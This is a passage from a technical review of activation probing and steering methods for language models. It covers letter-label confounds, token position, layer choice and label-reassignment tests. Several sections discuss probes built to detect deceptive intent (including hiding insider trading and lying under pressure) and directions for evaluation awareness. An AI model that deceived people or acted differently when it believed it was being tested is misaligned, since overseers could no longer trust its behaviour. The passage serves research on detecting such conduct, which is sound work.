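It then compared the sets of directions that best captured each contrast across medicine, finance, sport and code. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the reckless-or-careful directions overlapped with the style directions by 0.182 and with the topic directions by 0.097. The expected overlap for random directions was about 0.0016. So most of the contrast was neither style nor topic, but a measurable part was style. The reverse design doesn't remove this confound, and estimating its size required the control sets.

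#### The same message with a different purpose

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied whether a model represents what a user wants from it. Each message ended with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The preceding sentence showed whether the sender wanted recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism ("Be blunt"). Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each purpose, and trained probes on the activation just before Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct replied.

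In a deliberately leaky version, with distinctive wording for each purpose and no phrasings held back for testing, the probe was 100% accurate at every layer tested, even layer 6. Although the messages ended identically, attention had already carried traces of the earlier wording to the position where the probe read the activations. Kwon then trained the probe on seven phrasings and tested it on the eighth. Accuracy fell to 74% at layer 6 but was 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. On the same test, a classifier given only which words occurred in the message scored 48%, about the same as guessing.

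The rise with depth is good evidence that the model computes something beyond the words. However, only the messages that asked for criticism contained a request, so the probe might have detected whether a message contained a request. Kwon added a version in which both kinds of message contained a request, such as asking the model to celebrate. The probe still reached 90% to 100% across four models, but the word-based classifier rose to 69%, so the wording was less well matched in this version.

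The mean-difference direction at layer 24 nevertheless failed to steer the model. By default, the model respected the user's wish for recognition 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Adding the mean-difference direction tended to lower this rate. Kwon attributes this to the direction being mixed up with the model's habit of offering feedback. Using a probe's weights at layer 30 raised the rate to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the type of direction, so either could explain the improvement. The purpose in this study is also the user's, not the model's.

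#### Honest and deceptive instructions

Deception probes use the reverse design most directly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same factual statement as its response. They trained a probe to detect which instruction preceded the statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe also worked on realistic cases such as hiding insider trading, where it scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one more than 96% of the time.

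Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens the probes read. In most of their work, they left out the last five tokens of each response, because a probe would otherwise read the word that made the statement true or false, such as "largest" or "smallest" after "The blue whale is the". A statement's truth alone could not reveal the instruction, because each statement followed both instructions, but a true statement after an instruction to deceive might look out of place.

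| Share of the variation in probe performance explained by | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The figures only weakly support Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The same facts follow both instructions, so their effect largely cancels in the comparison, just as the scenario does in a letter pair. The choice of facts should therefore matter little whether the probe has learned an intent, a role or a way of phrasing instructions. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they wrote 57 pairs of instructions.

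The probes' mistakes suggest that they respond to more than an intent to deceive. The one trained on the default instructions often flagged fiction as deceptive, along with a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who had orders to play down bad news. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It may equally have reacted to the orders, which were still in the context. On a set of questions in which models lie about facts under pressure, the default probe ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one only 37.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The best alternative, based on instructions about lying under pressure, reached 69.7%, but the researchers selected it after seeing the results.

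#### Combining the two designs

To compare chosen actions, a researcher can keep the scenario identical, append A or B, then add the same text to both prompts and read the activations there. The contexts then differ by one letter instead of a whole instruction, and the token at the point of reading is the same. Singh and Chaudhary use the closing parenthesis after the letter this way. The starting vector at that position then excludes the letter's embedding, but attention can still copy the letter's identity forward. In Phi-2, for example, attention copied "hot" to the position of "dog" in the first layer.

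## Where in the activations is the choice read?

In a 32-layer model, a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 residual-stream vectors, one for each token at each layer, and the researcher has to decide which of them to compare. The table goes through the client example from left to right, with the answer written as "(A)" and the model free to add an explanation.

| Position | What the model has processed | What a difference there could mean |
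|---|---|---|
| The full stop after "wrong" | The situation, but not the options | Nothing in a letter pair, where it is zero. In other designs, a different situation or instruction, or an early leaning towards one action |
| The colon after "Answer" | The situation, both options and the request for an answer | Again zero in a letter pair. In other designs, the coming choice or the text that caused it |
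| The letter | All of the above and the appended choice | The letter, the action it stands for, or both |
| The closing parenthesis | The same and a punctuation mark | The letter or the action, carried forward by attention, or preparation for an explanation |
| An average over a longer response | More of the response at each token | The action, along with the wording, tone and topic of the response |

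### Before the choice

The model cannot yet represent a choice between A and B at the full stop after "wrong", because it has not processed the options. Even after the options, the choice may take a few more tokens to become readable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Qwen3-4B choose between short-term and long-term options, then examined the four template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens are the same whatever the options are. In plots of the layer-31 activations, the prompts on which the model preferred the long-term option overlapped heavily with the others at the marker that ends the user's turn. The groups had separated cleanly by the word "assistant", three tokens later. Such plots show only the largest components of the activations, so a trained probe might have found the preference earlier.

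This is a reason to read at the colon rather than at the end of the scenario, but the researcher then needs a contrast other than the letter. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) changed only the verb in a request to Qwen3-8B, so that the request was either to carry out a task or to analyse it. This switched the first token of the reply between a marker that opens a tool call and ordinary text. The paper then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into the other to see whether the output changes, and located the decision to call a tool at the final prompt position, where it took its mean difference. The activation there influences the output, though it may also contain some information about the verb.

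A single position can also hold several pieces of information relevant to the choice. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared agent histories that differed in one token, which changed a fact about an object's lock. At the last prompt token, a mean-difference direction for the agent's next command, built from 150 pairs, reproduced most of the effect of copying the whole activation. Directions that read out the fact reproduced almost none of that effect (0.02 at most). In the client example, a direction that detects whether the model has registered the error could therefore differ considerably from one that makes it tell the client, even if both are computed from activations at the colon.

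Directions computed from activations at the last prompt token can change a model's choice. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averaged these activations over a few requests for each tool and subtracted one tool's average from another's. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding the difference to the activations switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of held-out tool pairs. But the requests for different tools have different texts, so the compared prompts don't share a scenario prefix. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the choice may also change during the reasoning, which comes after the last prompt token.

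### At the letter and just after it

Panickssery and colleagues read the activation at the answer letter. If the answer format is "(A)", the next token will almost always be the closing parenthesis, whichever letter was chosen, so predicting it should add little to the difference between the paired activations. However, the vector still contains the embedding of the letter.

Reading at the closing parenthesis leaves out that embedding, but by then the model may be preparing to write different explanations. Singh and Chaudhary chose this position for their evaluation-awareness directions because they wanted the state just after the model had processed the answer but before the sequence ended.

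The layer-by-layer results are mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the directions from layers 8 to 16 ranked evaluation prompts above ordinary ones 62% to 72% of the time, which looks like a stable signal. In Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 44%, 75%, 44% and 72% at layers 12 to 15. Each layer only adds an update to the vector, so a real signal is unlikely to appear and disappear from one layer to the next. In Phi-3 Medium, the figure fell to 22% at layers 19, 24 and 27. This is far enough below 50% to mean that the direction separated the prompts fairly well, but ranked ordinary prompts above evaluation ones.

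These scores average over every token of the new prompts, so they test whether the direction carries over to other text, not whether the parenthesis is a better place to read than the letter. Singh and Chaudhary's tables don't compare the two positions. The reasons for reading at the parenthesis are mostly practical, since it is easy to find in every prompt and reading there removes one obvious confound.

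### Over a whole response

If each prompt ends in a full response, the researcher can average the activations over the response's tokens. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) does this for behaviours such as preferring owls to eagles. It leaves out the system prompt and the question, averages the results within each group of responses, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Using many tokens makes the result depend less on the last word of a response, but the result also includes the other differences between the responses.

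An average can also mix text about the chosen option with text about the rejected one. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat whether it would rather have a small cake now or a larger one later, and compared the activation at each token of its reply with their myopic-reward direction. The activations pointed away from that direction where the model chose the later cake, but towards it at "just a small one now", where the model mentioned the cake it had turned down. In another reply, the model refused to help hack an Instagram account, but the activations at the words describing the hack pointed away from the refusal direction. In both replies, the similarity followed the content of each phrase more closely than the model's decision.

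### Do different positions give the same direction?

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt on Llama 2 7B Chat. It used 36 multiple-choice datasets about the assistant's behaviour and personality, with 250 training questions from each, and took all activations from layer 13.

Four of the seven prompt types include an appended answer, and the researchers read the activation there. The answer appears alone, with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, with five worked examples, or with both. The remaining three types stop before the answer, and the researchers read the activation at the last prompt token. In these three, the contrast must come from an instruction, a set of examples, or both.

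The researchers then added each direction to the model on 500 held-out questions per dataset and measured the change in the gap between its raw scores for the two answers. On average, all seven types widened the gap in favour of the intended behaviour, and none was clearly better than the others. Yet the cosine similarities between the directions ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86.

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
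|---|---|
| Appended answer with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All four types with an appended answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| All three types without one | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The lowest values must therefore come from comparing a direction read at the answer with one read before it. Braun and colleagues suggest this is because producing an answer token requires different computations from producing the token after it. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap, because repeating the procedure for the same prompt type with 200 to 500 training examples gave directions with a similarity above 0.99.

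Nearly perpendicular directions can have similar effects if they share a small component that affects the answer. Suppose that activations have three entries and only the first one affects the answer. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but both add 1 to the first entry and so steer equally well. The real directions might share a component like this, or they might change the answer through different routes in the network. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

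Either way, the results are evidence against treating the mean difference from one type of prompt as *the* direction for a choice. A researcher who reads activations at the letter and another who reads them at the colon could both steer the model successfully with mostly different vectors. The vectors may share a component, but similar average effects are not enough to identify it.

For some behaviours there may be no consistent direction even at one position. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun and colleagues traced part of this variation to the training pairs. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, the activation differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. In the hardest, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to their average. The comparison covers only one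 layer of one older model, with multiple-choice answers and prompts that had an appended answer but no instruction or examples.

### Just before the model acts

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of token position when they measured steering on free-form responses. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of behaviour: mentioning a topic, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. They varied the text used to compute each direction, and whether they took the activations at its last token or averaged them over all its tokens. The scores below are the average share of responses that showed the behaviour and remained readable.

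| Text the model processed | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering directions read from the last token before the answer worked best, even though the text up to that point contained no example of the behaviour. Directions read from the answer alone, which did contain the behaviour, worked worst. Ye and colleagues call the position just before a behaviour the execution boundary. They argue that good steering directions come from what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

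To test this more directly, they stopped the text in the middle of an answer. For the topic "dog", one prompt asks for an answer about dogs and ends with "Mornings feel easier when I see my". The best source of directions in all three models was a prompt that combined an instruction, three complete examples and an unfinished answer like this one. They also improved the directions by subtracting the activation on a matched text without the instruction or examples. This removes the effects of chat formatting, the user's question and ordinary sentence continuation, much as a shared scenario removes the topic in a letter pair.

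The evidence for the execution boundary is good but has limitations. In Qwen2.5, averaging over the instruction, question and answer worked slightly better than reading the last token before the answer (0.527 against 0.506). Each score is also the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a researcher's first attempt could score lower. The most successful texts instruct the model to show the behaviour, so a direction from the boundary could contain the instruction as well as the coming action.

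Letter pairs only partly fit this scheme. The letter comes after the choice, which would make it a poor source. But it comes before any explanation, and Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 usually justifies whichever letter it is given. The activation at the letter may therefore contain preparation to argue for an action, which would help with steering free-form text. This could partly explain why Braun and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either position. They also measured only the model's preference between two listed answers, which is easier to steer than a full response.

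### Early, middle and late layers

Panickssery and colleagues compared layers by plotting the activations at the letter with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The points always separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the points showed no visible grouping by behaviour at layer 9 but did at layer 10.

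Before the first layer, the residual stream at the letter contains only the embedding of A or B. To connect A with "Tell the client", the model probably needs at least two attention steps. One would link the words of each option to the label in front of them, and another would carry information from the option labelled A to the final A. The second step depends on the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer.

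The last layers mainly determine the next token. At the colon, that token is the answer letter, so a difference between the paired prompts in these layers may be little more than "A" versus "B". The middle layers are the best candidates for reading the action itself, because the model has had enough layers to interpret the options but is not yet mainly computing its output.

Steering results broadly agree. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each layer's direction in turn and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The layer 13 direction still worked when they added it at other layers, and worked even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then. The drop could also occur because residual-stream vectors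 grow with depth, so a vector of fixed length makes a smaller relative change in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that using the same multiplier at every layer could have affected which layer appeared best.

They also compared the Llama 2 chat model with the base model, which has not had chat training. The two models' directions were unusually similar between layers 7 and 15, and directions from the base model steered the chat model well at layers 10 to 15. Much of what the method reads in the middle layers therefore predates chat training. This fits a general representation of refusing or agreeing at least as well as a disposition of the assistant.

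Newer models also respond best within a limited band of layers, but not always the same one. The table gives relative depth, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Model | Layers | Best layers for steering | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | Raj |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | Raj |
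| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | Raj |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 19–22 | 0.54–0.63 | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |

Raj's results cover the same seven behaviours in each model, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the later band in Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 result covers only time preference. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) also places the decision to call a tool in the middle to late layers. Layer 13, which the Llama 2 work used, comes well before the best band in Qwen2.5, so each new model needs its own layer sweep.

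The best layer for detection can also differ from the best one for steering. In Qwen3 4B, probes for time preference were most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. On Rios-Sialer and colleagues' scale, the model scored 0.17 without steering, and the strongest steering raised this to 1.39 at layer 22, 1.14 at layer 23 and 0.87 at layer 25. According to several of their other methods, the attention part of layer 24 is important for the preference. A direction added after that layer can't affect its attention part, which may explain some of the decline, although the decline starts at layer 23.

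### The residual stream or a single attention head

The residual stream at the letter combines the letter's embedding with the output of every earlier layer. A single attention head adds only information from the positions it attends to. If one head at the letter attended mainly to "Tell the client about the error", its output might represent the action with much less information about the letter.

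Li and colleagues read individual heads for a similar reason in their work on truthfulness, but finding the right heads is difficult. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024. Even if all of them were useless and independent of each other, the best would score about 66% on a test of 100 two-way questions by luck. Researchers therefore have to select heads on one set of questions and report their accuracy on another. Panickssery and colleagues count avoiding this search as an advantage of reading the residual stream, although they suggest that reading elsewhere could show more precisely where a behaviour is represented.

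Reading only attention heads can also miss part of the computation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ranked the parts of Qwen3 4B by how strongly patching them affected the model's time preference. The top four were the attention parts of layers 24 and 21 and the feed-forward parts of layers 35 and 31. Reading only attention heads would have missed the two feed-forward parts. The residual stream after layer 35 includes all four contributions.

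More recent methods try to choose the location systematically. *REAL* trains a small network on the activations of each head or layer to separate the part relevant to a behaviour from the rest, and uses the result to decide where to steer. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the activations inside a single head or feed-forward block are themselves a mixture, and steers selected dimensions instead of whole blocks. Both methods still need contrasting examples, so choosing the location more precisely does not correct for badly matched pairs.

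Finding a signal in the expected region doesn't mean that the region is dedicated to it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained probes for how reliable a chain of reasoning was, which is unrelated to time preference. These probes were about 95% accurate at layers 19 to 31, the same region where the team had located the preference.

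## Does the difference encode the action or only the answer label?

The paired activations at the answer letter would differ even if the model ignored what the options mean. Plots by Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the letter may account for the larger part of the difference. The usual remedy is to counterbalance the pairs by swapping the letters in half of them.

### What averaging does to the letter

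Take the client example, and always subtract the "say nothing" activation from the "tell" activation. Let b be the part of the difference that comes from the action, and l the part that comes from having the letter A instead of B. The difference for pair i is then

d_i = b + s_i l + e_i,

where s_i is +1 if "tell" is option A and −1 if it is option B, and e_i is noise from the particular scenario. If "tell" is A in a share p of the pairs, the average of s_i is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Over many pairs the noise roughly cancels, so the mean-difference direction is

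v = b + (2p − 1) l.

Suppose that b has length 2, l has length 10, and the two are perpendicular.

| How the researcher assigns the letters | Length of the letter part in v | Cosine similarity of v and b |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell" is always A (p = 1) | 10 | 0.20 |
| "Tell" is A in 70% of pairs (p = 0.7) | 4 | 0.45 |
| A coin toss for each of 100 pairs | about 1 | about 0.89 |
| "Tell" is A in exactly half (p = 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

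At p = 0.7, the letter part is still twice as long as the action part. Assigning the letters by coin toss shrinks the letter part but usually doesn't remove it. The average of 100 random values of +1 and −1 typically differs from zero by 1/√100 = 0.1, which leaves a letter part of length 1, and using 400 pairs only halves that length. The researcher can easily avoid this by assigning the letters in exactly equal numbers, and should check the balance again after setting aside questions for testing.

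Writing every scenario in both orders balances the letters exactly and lets the researcher measure and report the size of the letter part, l. Apart from noise, the two orders give differences of b + l and b − l. Averaging them gives b, and subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives l.

### What counterbalancing cannot remove

The formula assumes that a letter has the same effect whichever action it stands for. Suppose instead that the activation contains an extra component, k, only when "tell" is option A. This could happen if the model treats disclosure as the recommended answer when it comes first in the list. The difference is then b + l + k when "tell" is A and b − l when it is B, and the average is

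v = b + (2p − 1) l + p k.

At p = 0.5, the letter part l is gone but half of k remains. No other value of p helps, because reducing p brings l back. This is an interaction between letter and action, which the researcher can find only by testing the direction separately on questions where "tell" is A and questions where it is B.

Counterbalancing also cancels the letter's effect only in the average, not in each new activation. Suppose we use the balanced direction b as a probe, and b and l have a cosine similarity of 0.2 instead of being perpendicular. Changing the letter then moves the probe's score by 10 × 0.2 = 2, as much as changing the action does. The probe can therefore misclassify the action when only the letter changes, even though the letter's effect cancelled out when b was computed.

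### The same problem with "Yes" and "No"

Burns and colleagues dealt with an earlier form of the problem by subtracting the average activation for each answer word. In the notation above, the difference between a "Yes" and a "No" activation is l + t_i b + e_i, where l comes from the two words, b comes from truth, and t_i is +1 if "Yes" is the true answer and −1 if "No" is. They balanced their datasets, so the average difference is close to l, and subtracting it leaves b or −b for each question.

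The same step can remove the letter part when the letter pairs are unbalanced. The researcher subtracts the average A activation from every A activation, does the same for B, and then averages "tell" minus "say nothing". The result is [1 − (2p − 1)²] b, which is 0.84 b at p = 0.7. At p = 1 it is zero, because the action can't be separated from its letter in the data.

Burns and colleagues had no labels showing which statement in each pair was true, so they could not average the differences from false to true. They trained a probe called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

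*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) found that removing the average effect of the answer word is not always enough, because a feature shared by both prompts can still create a difference between them. For example, half of the scenarios might involve a lawyer, and the model might process "Yes" differently after those. Subtracting one overall average would leave this variation in place, and CCS could learn to detect lawyers. A labelled average is safer, as long as "tell" is A equally often in scenarios with and without a lawyer.

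Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on Llama 2 7B with nine datasets, using 30 random starting points for each. On statements about cities, accuracy was about 99% from every starting point. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. They attribute such failures to datasets that do not isolate a single contrasting feature.

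They also trained probes with only one of the two rules. Accuracy on the city statements fell to 70% with only the rule that probabilities add up to 1, but was 98% with only the rule favouring confident answers. The confidence rule favours directions along which the activations vary most, so CCS tends to find the largest remaining difference, which is truth only if the pairs were built well. Reading the activations at the full stop after the answer word, instead of at the word itself, raised accuracy on SNLI to 85% but lowered it from 100% to 91% on numerical comparisons.

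A more direct check is to cross the answer word with the content. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired safe statements with harmful opposites and followed each with both "Yes" and "No", which gives four prompts per pair. They then computed a contradiction index from the probe's probabilities:

p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

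A probe that responds only to the word "Yes" accepts both opposites and scores 1, while one that responds consistently to the content scores 0. For the client example, the four prompts would pair each of the questions "Do you tell the client?" and "Do you keep quiet?" with "Yes" and with "No".

### Letter bias after counterbalancing

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested whether counterbalancing is enough for pairs that end in an appended letter. They used 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and split the target answers equally between A and B. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", they balanced those too. They measured steerability by how quickly the gap between the target answer's raw score and its opposite's grows as steering strength increases.

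Steerability still depended on the label. Steering was easier on a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal when the target answer was B, and on one about the model's awareness of being a language model when it was A. Steering toward "Yes" was generally easier than toward "No", but neither A nor B was generally easier. The label explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

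An average over a balanced test set can hide a bias towards one answer letter. If steerability were 3 when the target is A and −1 when it is B, the average would be 1, which looks like success, but the direction would push towards the intended action by 1 and towards the letter A by 2.

Tan and colleagues point out that correcting the model's initial preference for a letter cannot fix the problem, because the bias is in how much steering changes the answer. Their data were already balanced, so a simple leftover letter component is an unlikely cause. The direction may contain an interaction like k, or adding the same direction may have different effects after different lists of options. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

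### Reassigning the labels

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* introduced the most thorough test, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, in August 2026. It keeps the direction fixed and changes the answer encoding. The effect should move to the action's new letter if the direction represents the action, but stay with the original letter if the direction represents the letter.

The main experiment used NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. In one pair, someone cooks food on a boat, which is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. Both prompts list the options as A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected), and end before the answer. The paper took the mean difference at the last token, using up to 2,048 pairs for each of three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected). It tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1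 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The table shows the paper's results from adding the fixed directions under all six label assignments. Each figure is the change in the log odds of the target over its opposite, minus the change from random vectors of the same length. The letter column compares the letters the two labels had when the direction was built, and the meaning column compares the letters they have in the test.

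| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original labels, steering multiplied the odds of the target by about 100. Most of that effect stayed with the old letters after every reassignment of the letters, and in two cases the direction pushed the model away from the intended meaning. The result under the original labels alone would normally be taken as evidence of strong control over the model's judgement.

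Meaning still contributed to the effect. A direction that affected only letters would have kept its effect of 4.63 on the original letters, but the effect fell to between 3.00 and 4.13. If such a direction left the third letter halfway between the other two, it would also score about 0 on meaning when two labels trade places, because one of the three contrasts would reverse and the other two would each keep half of their effect. Two of the three swaps in the table score above 0, at 0.56 and 2.18.

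Reassigning the letters alone cannot separate the effect of a letter from the effect of its place in the list, because A always comes first. The paper therefore also varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect followed the label more than the row. It carried over more weakly to the corresponding new labels, for example from C to Z. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. The direction therefore contains more than a preference for one particular token, but its effect depends heavily on the original letters.

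In this larger test, Qwen followed meaning more than labels (2.20 against 1.55), while the other three models did the opposite. The models' average accuracies were only 47% to 51%, when guessing would give 33%. But the main result held among the 309 pairs for which a model answered correctly under all six assignments, so poor understanding of the reassigned labels does not explain it.

### Where the label effect comes from

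Layer depth made a large difference. The paper repeated the test at four depths, using directions of equal length and measuring changes in probability. Halfway through the models, the effect on the intended meaning was larger than the effect on the original letters by 0.061. At three quarters of the depth, which the main test used, the effect on the letters was larger by 0.236. This supports reading in the middle layers.

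Taking the direction earlier in the prompt, at the end of the scenario and before the question and options, reduced its effect on the letters from 0.218 to 0.004 and its effect on meaning from 0.017 to 0.007. The earlier direction hardly steered the model, so its smaller effect on the letters does not show that it represents the social norm more purely. The scenario text may contain the relevant information in a form that this kind of steering does not use.

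To locate the label effect within the steering direction, the paper worked out which changes to the activation would raise one letter's score relative to another's. Between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of the score difference's sensitivity to these changes. The part of the steering direction in these dimensions had 15.4% of its squared length (about 39% of its length) but kept 96.3% of the effect on the original letters. The rest of the direction kept only 1.0% of the effect.

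Some of this concentration is expected, because the dimensions were chosen for their influence on the letters. But random vectors of the same length within those dimensions had an effect of only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the actual component. A researcher who examines the whole direction could therefore be looking mainly at the difference between an engineer and a chef, while a much smaller component changes the answer. Removing that component did not make the direction follow meaning better.

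Even without steering, the action a model chooses can also depend on whether it has to answer with a letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B how urgently the patients in 60 medical cases needed care. Each case had two prompts with the same description, one ending with instructions to choose a letter from A to D and the other asking for a free-text answer. On conversational descriptions, Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 percentage points more accurate in free text, while Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate.

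Fraile Navarro and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Probes on these features over the case description ranked emergencies above other cases 95% to 100% of the time in both formats. Urgency was harder to read at the last token before the answer letter. In both Gemma models, features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions made up over 91% of the absolute direct contributions to the letter scores. The medical features they had identified contributed nothing.

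The choice of features makes the zero less striking. There were only three medical features per layer, chosen because they distinguish medical text from other text, and there is no reason to expect such features to favour one level of urgency over another. The calculation also leaves out anything later layers do with the features. In a letter pair, most of what the shared multiple-choice instructions add should cancel. The results are a stronger warning about directions taken just before the answer, where the model is turning its assessment of the case into a letter.

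### When the direction follows the meaning

The paper found the opposite on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people judge to be bad, ok or good. The effect on the intended meaning was larger than the effect on the original letters under all five reassignments. In one, the effect was 0.196 on the meaning and 0.102 on the letters. In another, where bad became C, ok became B and good became A, the effect was 0.067 on the meaning and slightly negative on the letters.

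This is good evidence that a mean difference does not have to be mainly about labels, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the dataset from that of the layer. The paired prompts described different actions instead of one behaviour in two contexts, so their meanings may have differed more. The directions for Llama, Mistral and Gemma also came from about halfway through the models, where the NormBank directions followed meaning too.

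The result on MNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, was closer to NormBank's. The average effect followed the original letters more than meaning under all five reassignments. Qwen was again the exception and followed meaning under all five. On NormBank, a version of the method that steers selected attention heads instead of the residual stream also followed the original letters more than meaning in the three models where it worked.

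### How far this applies to appended letters

These tests give only indirect evidence about counterbalanced pairs that end in a letter. The NormBank prompts differ in their context and stop before the answer. "Expected" was always C when the paper built the direction, so the letter was completely tied to the meaning, as at p = 1 in the calculation above. A strong letter effect is unsurprising under those conditions.

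The paper's closest test of counterbalancing uses a direction averaged over all six label assignments and scaled to the same length. The table shows the effect on the original labels minus the effect on meaning, so a negative value indicates that the direction had a larger effect on meaning.

| Model | Built with one assignment | Averaged over six |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
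| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

Balancing helped in every model, and Mistral was the only one that still followed labels slightly more than meaning. The averaged direction also had a larger effect when the model answered in words such as "expected" (3.91, up from 2.85). Its effect under the original lettering fell from 4.62 to 1.26, which suggests that most of the original effect depended on the lettering. The paper tested the averaged direction on the same six assignments used to build it, so the improvement could be smaller with other encodings.

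Pairs that end in a letter also provide some direct evidence. The paper rebuilt the directions of Panickssery and colleagues for Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat and swapped A and B in the test questions. For hallucination and refusal, the effect was 0.94 to 1.10 times its original size. A direction that mainly encoded the letter could not have kept its effect. But these are averages over at most 50 questions per behaviour, so they could hide the kind of bias that Tan and colleagues found between questions with different target letters.

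Some directions built from answer letters also change free-text answers, in which the model never has to choose a letter. This is a good argument against the claim that the difference encodes *only* the label, because if b were zero, adding the direction should not make a model more likely to invent facts in ordinary prose. In the same paper, the hallucination and sycophancy directions increased those behaviours in free text on average, but the refusal direction did not increase refusals, despite its large effect on multiple-choice answers.

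The reply does not establish how much of the direction is about the action. At p = 0.7 in the example, the letter part is twice as long as b, but b still has length 2 and could change free-text answers. The multiple-choice result could therefore come mostly from the letter and the free-text result from b. A free-text effect also doesn't show whether b represents the action or a tone or style that usually goes with it. In the client example, the researcher could measure the letter's share by reassigning A and B on held-out questions. To find out whether b represents disclosure, the researcher would need scenarios where silence has the longer or more formal wording.

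## Does an appended choice show what the model itself intends?

Suppose a researcher has balanced the letters, and the mean-difference direction now represents telling the client, regardless of which letter that option has. How the model relates to that act is still unclear, and the difference might represent any of four things.

| What the difference might represent | In the client example | What would be evidence for it |
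|---|---|---|
| Having read a choice | The model has processed a text in which the assistant tells the client | A difference in activations after the choice |
| Being committed to the choice from then on | The model goes on to write the correction and defend it | A continuation that fits the appended choice |
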